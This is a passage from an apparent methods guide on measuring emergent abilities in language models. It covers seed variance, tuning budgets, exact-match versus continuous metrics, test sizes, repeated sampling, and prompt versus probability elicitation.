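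Not every result varies this much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which reports the additional Pythia seeds, found benchmark scores to be mostly stable. On four tests where the models scored better than chance, only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked.

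This is compatible with the repetition results, although the model sizes and number of seeds are the same. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so gains on some cancel losses on others. The individual answers were much less stable than the scores. On two science tests, agreement between runs of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect. On several harder tests, every run scored no better than guessing, so the similar scores are not evidence that the ability is stable.

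Some individual mechanisms are predictable too. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict that the token that followed it will come next again. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports when these heads formed in six training set-ups, with three seeds each. The average formation time ranged from about 800 to 20,000 training updates, depending on batch size and context length, but the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 16%. The set-up therefore affected the timing far more than the seed did, although three seeds could easily miss a rare exception.

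Comparisons between two methods need repeated runs even when the ability is present, because the difference may be small. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that the seed and data order could change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Many reported improvements at this scale are only about 2 points. Repeated runs would not have helped on the paper's simplest two-step reasoning test, where all the models could only guess. Fine-tuning results also vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with new seeds and reports a spread about twice the error from having only 1,000 test questions.

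How much results vary between runs depends on the outcome measured, as two studies show. Both trained models on artificial languages, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), 3-billion-parameter models gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds on an average of several tests, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) measured how many training tokens the method saved in models with 154 million or more parameters. Only one set-up brought a consistent improvement. Three runs of the same set-up often gave conflicting results, so a researcher who ran each set-up once could have reported either a benefit or a harm.

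The 3-billion-parameter study compared the two methods within each seed, which is good practice because it removes the random variation that both runs share. Three seeds are a reasonable start for a benchmark average, but at a size where only some runs acquire an ability, the minimum is closer to ten.

### Poor training settings

A model can also lack an ability because its training settings, or hyperparameters, are poor. These include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text per update. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much tuning small models need. They drew combinations of seven settings at random, trained a model with each, and used the best results from models of 4 to 34 million parameters to fit a scaling law for loss. They then checked its predictions on models of 67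 to 268 million parameters.

With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training made the predictions much more precise, but the law was recognisable without it.

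Tuning gets easier as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. By the same formula as for seeds, a 95% chance of finding at least one combination that good takes 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. This target is fairly loose, so fitting an accurate law took many more tries.

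Lourie and colleagues attribute the trend to a fall in γ, the number of settings that effectively matter, to about one as models grow. If the random seed doesn't affect the loss, the expected gap between the best loss in M tries and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). They calculate that about 14 tries with γ = 1 do as well as 100 with γ = 2 or about 860 with γ = 3.

If researchers studying emergence give every model size the same few tuning runs, the small models will usually fall further short of their best performance than the large ones. The benefit of scale will then look bigger than it is, and researchers may record a small model as a failure when it could have learned the task.

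Lourie and colleagues varied the settings but kept the seeds fixed, so the figure of 256 doesn't estimate how many seeds an experiment needs. They also measured loss, which they treat as a stand-in for capability when the training data stay the same. An experiment on an emergent ability has to account for variation from both settings and seeds. It makes sense to tune the settings first, using loss, and then train the chosen combination again with new seeds. The best run in a large search wins partly by luck, so its original score should not count as one of the repeats.

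### A design question answered with small models

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the question of where to put a language model's normalisation layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a workable range. The original design put them after each main block (post-norm), and most later models put them before it (pre-norm).

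The team trained pre-norm models with 128 combinations of settings at each of three sizes: 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm models were harder to tune, so the team tried 511, 512 and 128 combinations at those sizes. When training data grow in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size. One run with 1 billion parameters then takes as much computation as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. At these rates, all 1,535 runs together used about as much computation as 4.6 runs at 1 billion, and the 134-million-parameter models account for 4 of those.

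Pre-norm did better over the sizes tested. Its good settings also became much more common as the models grew, while many post-norm runs remained stuck at a worse loss. The prediction for larger sizes depends on whether both designs would eventually reach the same lowest loss. If they would, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own limit, the fitted curves put post-norm ahead at some size beyond those tested. The researchers favour pre-norm because the curves are most reliable near the data and because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice. They knew the accepted answer beforehand, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction on an open question. The experiment does show that a few hundred low-compute runs can reveal a difference in tuning difficulty that researchers would have mistaken for a difference in quality if they had run each design only once.

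### Splitting a budget between sizes and repeats

Because training compute rises steeply with model size, giving up one large run frees enough compute for many small ones. The table compares two plans that use almost the same total compute, counting one run at 34 million parameters as one unit and assuming that training data grow with model size.

| Parameters | Cost of one run | Plan A: runs | Plan B: runs |
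|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 134 million | 16 | 2 | 15 |
| 537 million | 256 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.07 billion | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| Total cost | | 2,594 | 2,574 |

If 30% of runs acquire an ability at 134 million parameters, plan A misses it there 49% of the time and plan B 0.5% of the time. If 80% of runs acquire it at the largest size, plan A misses it there 4% of the time and plan B 20%. Plan B is therefore better for testing a claim that small models lack an ability or acquire it only sometimes, and plan A is better for a claim that the largest model has it. If every size trains on the same amount of text, as in Pythia, compute rises only in proportion to size, so small runs save much less of it.

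Researchers can start by training two or three models at each size their budget allows, then add seeds at sizes where the runs disagree and at the sizes just below and above the smallest one that succeeds. Sizes well below that need extra runs only if researchers want to conclude that models of those sizes cannot learn the task.

The best split is different when the aim is to fit a straight trend in log loss against log size and extend it to a larger model. Lourie and colleagues calculate how strongly an error at each size affects the prediction. With K sizes, the weight of size j is

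hⱼ = 1/K + (u* − ū)(uⱼ − ū) / Σ(uₖ − ū)²

where uⱼ is the logarithm of that size, ū is the average of these logarithms and u* is the logarithm of the target size. For four evenly spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An error at the largest size passes into the prediction in full, while an error at the second-smallest has no effect.

The largest size should therefore get most of the computation, even though it gets fewer runs than the size below it. If each size is four times the one before and needs 16 times as much computation per run, their formula gives the largest size half as many runs as the next largest and eight times the total computation. Their example assumes that computation per run rises only in proportion to size, which lowers that ratio from eight to about three. They have not yet tried the plan in practice. It applies to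 a smooth quantity such as loss, whereas an ability that some runs have and others lack does not follow a straight line.

### When only one model of each size exists

Most released families contain one model of each size, and outside researchers cannot train another. One model's success or failure does not show what share of other training runs at that size would succeed, so conclusions have to name the model tested. For example, a study can report that "Llama 3.1 8B did not solve these problems", but not that "models with 8 billion parameters cannot solve them".

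A consistent pattern across several sizes is more convincing than any single result. If the three smallest models in a family fail and the three largest succeed, luck is an unlikely explanation. If each model had a 50% chance of success, this exact pattern would occur one time in 64. The threshold's location would still be uncertain, since retraining the third or fourth model might reverse its result.

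When a model's weights are open, researchers can also reset some of them to random values and retrain the model many times, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen. If the runs split into two groups, a single released model is a poor guide to how models of its size perform. If all the runs succeed, that is weaker evidence that the released model is typical, because the rest of the network keeps what it learned in the original training.

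Public collections with several seeds per size cover only small models. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 versions of BERT, an older model that does not generate text, and ten of GPT-2 with 124 or 355 million parameters. Their own runs cover models with up to 410 million parameters. Another group trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design on 210 billion tokens each, but by 2025 had not released the snapshots from training. By the usual estimate, those ten runs together took about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, four times as much as training the largest Pythia model.

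## Choosing a metric and a test large enough to detect weak ability

Training more models does not help if the test cannot detect the ability. A model that can partly do a task may still score zero, either because the metric (the rule that turns answers into a score) gives no credit for partly correct answers, or because the test has too few questions to include a rare success. Both problems affect small models most, so they can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

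### How exact-match scoring can turn a steady gain into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create many emergent abilities by their choice of metric. The argument starts from a scaling law like that of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the loss per token, L(N), falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability p of getting one token right is

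p(N) = e^(−L(N))

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that answers are k tokens long and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if all of it is right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^k. A metric that counts wrong tokens instead has an average of k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For answers of ten tokens, the two metrics compare as follows.

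| Probability that one token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens per answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first change adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score and the second adds 32. An experimenter with one model at each of these levels would see a flat line and then a steep climb, although the models improved steadily.

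Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. If mistakes tend to occur together, exact match distorts less than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, the exact-match score equals the per-token accuracy, p.

The distortion is also weaker for short answers. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and the model got each one right or wrong independently, accuracy per digit would have risen from 43% to 93%. That rise is smaller than the one in exact-match scores, but still large. Because there was no model between these two sizes, nobody can tell how abrupt it was.

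### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and the curve became smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

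This is the best evidence in the paper because it comes from rescoring the same outputs. But the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and a smooth curve through four widely spaced points cannot rule out a jump between them.

For BIG-Bench, the researchers mostly had to rely on published results. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, since popular metrics would account for many of the cases anyway. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's results on several multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score,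 which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required getting several characters in a row right. These experiments show that a metric can create apparent emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

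The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version says it may be responsible for some of them, and that language models may well have others that are real.

### Thresholds that remain under finer scores

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), argued that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to measure whether the model can add, and any rule for assigning that credit would be arbitrary. Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

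Wei also pointed to tasks where a finer metric does not remove the jump. On a BIG-Bench task involving the phonetic alphabet, the loss on the right answer has a large kink as models grow. On modified arithmetic, the loss is only slightly smoother than the score. Several partial-credit metrics in BIG-Bench rise sharply at the same scale as exact match.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested snapshots from throughout training on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, all three model sizes followed the same curves. Scores on eight datasets improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores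 stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. For a question with several options, the Brier score is the sum, over all options, of

(probability the model gave the option − 1 if the option is right, or 0 if it is wrong)²

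and lower is better. The threshold remained under both metrics. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only in a way that required no knowledge of the answers. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of four-option questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Moving from one habit to the other halves the Brier score, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

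Du and colleagues think this also explains the smooth LaMDA curves. Assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks they plotted. The smaller models would then have improved only in how they guessed.

Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams, so exact-match scoring could still partly explain the GSM8K thresholds. The figure of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokenizer. They could not check the thresholds on Pythia, because even its largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K. In their results, scores stay flat and then climb gradually, which supports the claim that small models' scores fail to predict the rise, but not the claim that the rise is sudden.

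*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) suggests that multiple-choice tests are less predictable than the 2023 paper implied. It follows individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided this probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

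Multiple-choice accuracy can be hard to predict even when the probability of the right option changes smoothly with scale, because the probabilities of the wrong options change too. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has the remaining 60%. A continuous metric that depends on the wrong options may also be hard to predict.

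Metric choice thus explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reaches the same conclusion. A continuous metric also does not remove the variation between seeds, since the split that Zhao and colleagues found in retrained Qwen models remained when they measured probabilities.

### What the dispute changes in a design

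Suppose a group has models of up to 3 billion parameters that all score near zero on a task, and wants to know how a 70-billion-parameter model would do. If the metric is the cause of the near-zero scores, the group should spend its budget on a finer metric and more test questions. It can then use the small models it already has to study how the score changes from one to another.

If the task has a threshold of the kind Du and colleagues describe, a finer metric will only confirm that the small models are guessing. The group then needs models that have passed the threshold, but they do not have to be larger. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with 1.5 billion parameters were still close to guessing on MMLU after up to 375 billion training tokens, while one of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold. The group should therefore consider training a small model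 for longer, and should plot its results against loss as well as parameter count.

Wei's argument affects what the group can conclude more than which models it chooses. If the 70-billion-parameter model will be useful only when its whole answer is right, the group needs to know the model's exact-match score. A smooth rise in partial credit among small models can at most help predict that score, and the group has to test the prediction on a model size it left out when making it.

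Before training anything, the group can often find out which situation it is in by rescoring its existing models with a continuous metric and comparing them with a baseline that uses no information from the question, such as equal probability for every option. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise takes the main lesson of Du and colleagues to be that a metric should be interpreted against the baseline for its task. If the small models beat the baseline and improve with size, their scores carry information about the ability. If they stay at the baseline, there is no signal for a finer metric to detect, at least with the prompts used.

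### How much a score of zero rules out

A score of zero on n questions does not mean that the model's true accuracy is zero. The formula that gave an upper limit after failed training runs also works for failed questions. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the 95% upper limit on accuracy is close to

3 / n

It is 3% for 100 questions, 0.3% for 1,000 and 0.15% for the 2,000 problems of each kind in the GPT-3 arithmetic tests. The table shows how often a model with some ability would score zero.

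| True accuracy | 100 questions | 300 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% | practically never |

A test with too few questions can produce a false threshold even if nobody objects to the metric. Suppose four models of increasing size have true accuracies of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. With 100 questions, the three smaller models all score zero in about a quarter of experiments, even though accuracy rises tenfold across them. The ability then seems to appear suddenly in the largest model.

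Seeing one success also takes far fewer questions than measuring a difference between models. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 1% from one of 2%, an experiment needs about 2,300 questions per model if each model gets its own random sample. Giving every model the same questions usually lowers this number, because all the models then face the same mix of easy and hard questions.

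When a model can answer correctly by guessing, its baseline score is higher and random error is larger. On a four-option test with 100 questions, a model that only guesses scores 25% on average with a standard error of 4.3 points, so a score of 30% is little evidence of ability. To have a 95% chance of showing that a model with a true accuracy of 27% beats guessing, the test needs about 6,200 questions. MMLU, with about 14,000, is large enough, but most of its subjects are not. If guessing can't succeed, a model with 2% accuracy has a 95% chance of answering at least one of 149 questions correctly. Asking for a written answer instead of a choice can therefore make weak ability much easier to detect, provided it doesn't also make the task harder.

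These calculations assume that the questions are independent. A thousand questions made from ten templates, with only the names and numbers changed, may provide little more information than ten questions if a model tends to pass or fail all versions of a template together.

### Sampling the same question many times

When new questions take a lot of work to write, researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail on a single try but succeed at least once in a few thousand.

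Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a method called PassUntil. For each question, they drew answers until r were right (r was usually 1 or 2), then estimated the success rate as r divided by the number of answers drawn. They stopped at about 100,000 attempts if the model had still not succeeded. This let them measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero.

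They then used small models to predict a larger one. By the same reasoning as p^k, if the loss on every token of an answer falls towards zero as a power law at the same rate, the probability of the whole answer is

P(N) = e^(−cN^(−α))

so log(−log P) is a straight line when plotted against log N. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on program code and one on a mix of code and other text. They fitted the law to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results for 2.4 billion. One method fitted the average score on each test, and the other fitted each question separately, with help from the loss on the right answer where successes were too rare.

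| Test and model series | Measured success rate | Error when fitting the average | Error when fitting each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code series | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis), mixed series | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

The error of 0.05% in the paper's abstract is the lowest of the four. An error of a few per cent is still impressive for such low success rates, but the predictions extend only 1.6 times beyond the largest model in the fit. The more detailed method also did worse than the simple one on Emoji Movie, a task that researchers had often cited as emergent.

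Repeated sampling did not make every ability follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five tasks, success rose faster and faster relative to the law. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts per question. The researchers prove that if the success rate on each step of an answer follows the law, multiplying those rates makes progress slow down relative to it, so multi-step answers cannot explain the acceleration. They suggest that larger models may switch to a better internal method. However, each task had only 20 questions, and they describe their check of this explanation as superficial.

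The estimate r / K is also biased upwards when r is small. If the true success rate is 1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of 4.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Stopping at the second success gives an average of 1.9%. Using (r − 1) / (K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes the bias, as does drawing a fixed number of answers for every question. The bias matters less when predicting the same quantity at another model size than when claiming how often a model succeeds.

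More attempts at each question cannot fully replace more questions. A model with an average accuracy of 1% could have a 1% chance of solving each question on any attempt, in which case repeated sampling on a few questions will reveal the ability. It could also always solve one question in 100 and never solve the others. A test of 100 randomly chosen questions would then include no solvable question 37% of the time, and even 100,000 attempts at each would yield no correct answers.

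Real tests lie between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia models at 128 competition-style maths problems from the MATH dataset. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with k. The average over all problems improved much more slowly, because a small share of very hard problems accounted for most of the remaining failures. Problems with a success rate below 1/k mostly had no successes in k attempts. The researchers could count these problems but not measure their success rates, so they fitted a distribution of success rates in which the share of problems below 1/k matched the count.

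Results must also report the number of attempts. A model with 0.1% accuracy has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Random guessing can also succeed with enough attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a random guesser has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 tries. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", for this reason. Their method applies only where guessing has practically no chance of success, which rules out ordinary multiple-choice tests.

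### A procedure for choosing the metric and the test size

The experimenter should choose the score that would matter in use and record it, along with the threshold for success, before testing. If answers have ten tokens and a tool would be useful once it got 80% of them entirely right, the model must get each token right with a probability of about 0.978, assuming independence. A threshold chosen after testing can place a jump almost anywhere on a smooth curve, as the experiment with rebuilt photographs showed. Passing a useful threshold is worth reporting even when the improvement is gradual, but it is not evidence of a sudden change in the model.

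A short pilot with a continuous metric helps set the size of the test. If the weakest model in the study gets each token right with a probability of 0.5, its expected exact-match score on ten-token answers is about 0.1%. The test then needs about 3,100 questions for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 25,600 for an expected 25 successes, which would give a standard error of about a fifth of the rate. A computer can generate that many addition problems. If people have to write the questions, sampling several answers to each one can partly make up for having fewer questions. If neither is practical, the experimenter should report an upper limit for the weakest model's score instead of plotting a zero as a precise measurement.

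The report should give an exact-match score and a continuous score for every model size, along with the number of questions, the number of correct answers and the guessing baseline for each metric. When a model scores above the floor on both metrics, researchers can check whether the continuous score predicts the exact-match score. If errors are independent, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 should get about 35% of ten-token answers right. If it gets 60%, its errors cluster, and this calculation will underestimate the exact-match scores of other models in the series too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold that neither group has.

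A model can earn partial credit without getting better at the task, so partial-credit scores need checks. A model that has learned to answer addition problems with a number of the right length will get about one digit in ten right by luck, and will beat a smaller model that writes a sentence instead. Its score should be compared with the score of random numbers of the same length. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the right option can rise because the model has learned to answer with one of the listed letters, which raises the probability of the wrong options just as much.

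Averaging over tokens can also mislead. In an answer such as "The total cost of the tickets is 38 dollars", only the number tests the arithmetic, and a model can predict nearly all the other words without doing the sum. The experimenter should score only the number. For open questions, the probability of one reference answer can underrate a model that would give a correct answer with different wording. The same is true of programs, since many different solutions work. A nearly perfect program may also not run, so it is better to measure how often the model's programs pass the tests.

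## Giving a small model a fair test before recording a failure

A model that cannot follow the instructions scores zero even on a large test with a fine-grained metric. Before recording that a small model lacks an ability, the experimenter has to check that nothing else in the test caused it to fail.

### What a model did and what it is able to do

Psychologists and linguists separate performance, what someone does on one occasion, from competence, the underlying capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), drawing on Millière and Rathkopf, lists three reasons a language model might fail in a similar way. The task may make demands unrelated to the ability, the model may lack the computation to finish, or another process inside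 the network may interfere. A model may also receive "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so a wrong answer about its letters is weak evidence about reasoning.

Some linguists reject the distinction between competence and performance for language models. Katzir argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take him to mean that a network always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so extra time cannot improve its answer. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes a similar argument about sentences with nested clauses. This is plausible for a fixed prompt, but it doesn't cover a change of prompt, and models that write out their reasoning do use extra time. An experimenter doesn't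 have to settle the dispute, because on either view the model failed this form of the test, and only testing it on another form can show whether it would pass that one.

### How instructions, format and length hide ability

A task demand makes a test harder without being part of the ability being tested. For example, putting an addition problem in a story adds a task demand, while using larger numbers makes the addition itself harder. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands hurt small models more than large ones. They gave 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned, a more demanding and a less demanding version of each of four tasks.

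For two of the tasks, digit patterns and trick questions, the model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. For word prediction and grammar, either the model answered a question about the text or the researchers read its probabilities directly. On every task except word prediction, the researchers measured the gap between versions in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy. A small model with 80% accuracy on the easy version and 55% on the demanding one would have a gap of 1.19, and a large model with 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.75.

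The gap shrank significantly with model size on three of the four tasks, though only barely for grammar (p = 0.046), and the trend was not significant for the trick questions. In the Pythia models, the gap hardly changed with size on most tasks, perhaps because they had trained on about a tenth as much data as the others. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model on two of the tasks, and the ability appeared earlier in training with the less demanding version. The scale at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on how researchers test for it.

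The trick questions also show that a less demanding test can mislead. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but they preferred strange answers to both. If the test had offered only the correct and intuitive answers, the small models would have looked like careful reasoners.

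A small model's score also depends on the answer format. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, describes two formats for multiple-choice questions. In one, the prompt lists lettered options and the model replies with a letter. In the other, called cloze, the researcher puts each option after the question in turn and compares the probabilities the model gives to their words. GPT-3's developers got much better results with cloze. A small model may not have learned to connect a letter with an option, in which case its letter answers will be guesses even when it gives the right words the highest probability.

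The length of a problem can also make it harder for a model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of front/behind relations and asked each question in two equivalent forms. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.3% on chains of 4 to 73.1% on chains of 1,024. Qwen3.5-27B was either right on both forms or wrong on both for 95% of the pairs at length 4, but for only 79% at length 8. An experimenter who tests a small model only on long chains can't tell whether the logic or the length caused a failure.

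Many experiments test models of every size with the same minimal set-up. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varies the wording of its questions, but gives its open-weight models no worked examples and turns reasoning off where possible. It counts an answer as uncertain if the model's first token is not "Yes" or "No". This tests models from 270 million parameters upwards consistently, but gives the smallest ones little opportunity to show partial ability.

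### Prompted answers and direct probabilities

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs. A direct test gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". A prompted test quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next, so the model must also interpret a question about language.

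Hu and Levy compared these methods on six models: three Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict a final word, choose the more plausible of two words, judge a single sentence and compare two sentences. With three prompt wordings per task, the direct method nearly always did best. Prompted grammar judgements improved when the model saw both sentences together. In a small trial in Chinese, however, one GPT-3.5 model got 80% right with prompts and 60% with probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested.

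In later work with larger models, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models on grammar. Probabilities gave better scores for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompts gave better scores for models of that size or larger. The two methods often disagreed on individual items, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's prompted answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Prompts and probabilities seem to draw on partly different knowledge, so one cannot simply replace the other.

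Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested how 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters handle emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", a reply that stresses "senator" fits and one that stresses "book" does not. On 282 such pairs, comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the two replies beat chance at every size, while prompting small models to choose between them worked poorly. But the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 chose the right reply 95.3% of the time with one prompt, far above its score from probabilities. Pasternak suggests that the probabilities are noisy because models rarely produce such emphasis unasked. When he marked emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or italics, probabilities lost more accuracy than prompted choices, as expected if this explanation is right.

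Testing only with prompts would make this knowledge seem to emerge at a larger model size than it does, and measuring only probabilities would lead researchers to underestimate some of the largest models. Using both methods at every size avoids both mistakes.

### Elicitation steps in order of strength

The steps below start with changing a few words of the prompt and end with changing the model. Success at an earlier step is better evidence of what the model can do by itself.

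The first step is to try a simpler format, with shorter instructions, shorter texts and an answer the model can easily produce. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five variants of each prompt, varying the wording, order of instructions, worked examples, answer format and framing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a simpler policy for multiple-choice tests: trying both the lettered and the cloze format and keeping the better score. Success with a simpler format shows that the model has the ability, as long as the new prompt doesn't hint at the answer.

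When an experimenter tries several formats and keeps the best score, that score is likely to be too high by chance. On 100 four-option questions, a model that only guesses averages 25%, but the best of ten independent tries averages about 32%. The experimenter should choose the format on one set of questions and report the score on another.

Worked examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer to give. *Global PIQA* (2025) warns that without examples, even the cloze format can be difficult for models that have had only pretraining. If a model succeeds with examples, it can do the task once the form of the answer is clear. Eight solved sums teach very little arithmetic, so for addition, success with examples is nearly as strong evidence of ability as success without them. If the task is an invented pattern, the examples contain the rule, and success shows that the model can learn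 from a prompt.

Probability scoring can show that the model ranks the right answer above the wrong options it is given, but not that it can produce the right answer itself. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to the right answer and 0.01% to each wrong option, it passes every time, but it would write the right answer only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Letting the model attempt each question several times can show that it is able to produce the right answer. But a user benefits only if something else, such as a program that runs the code the model wrote, can pick out the correct attempt.

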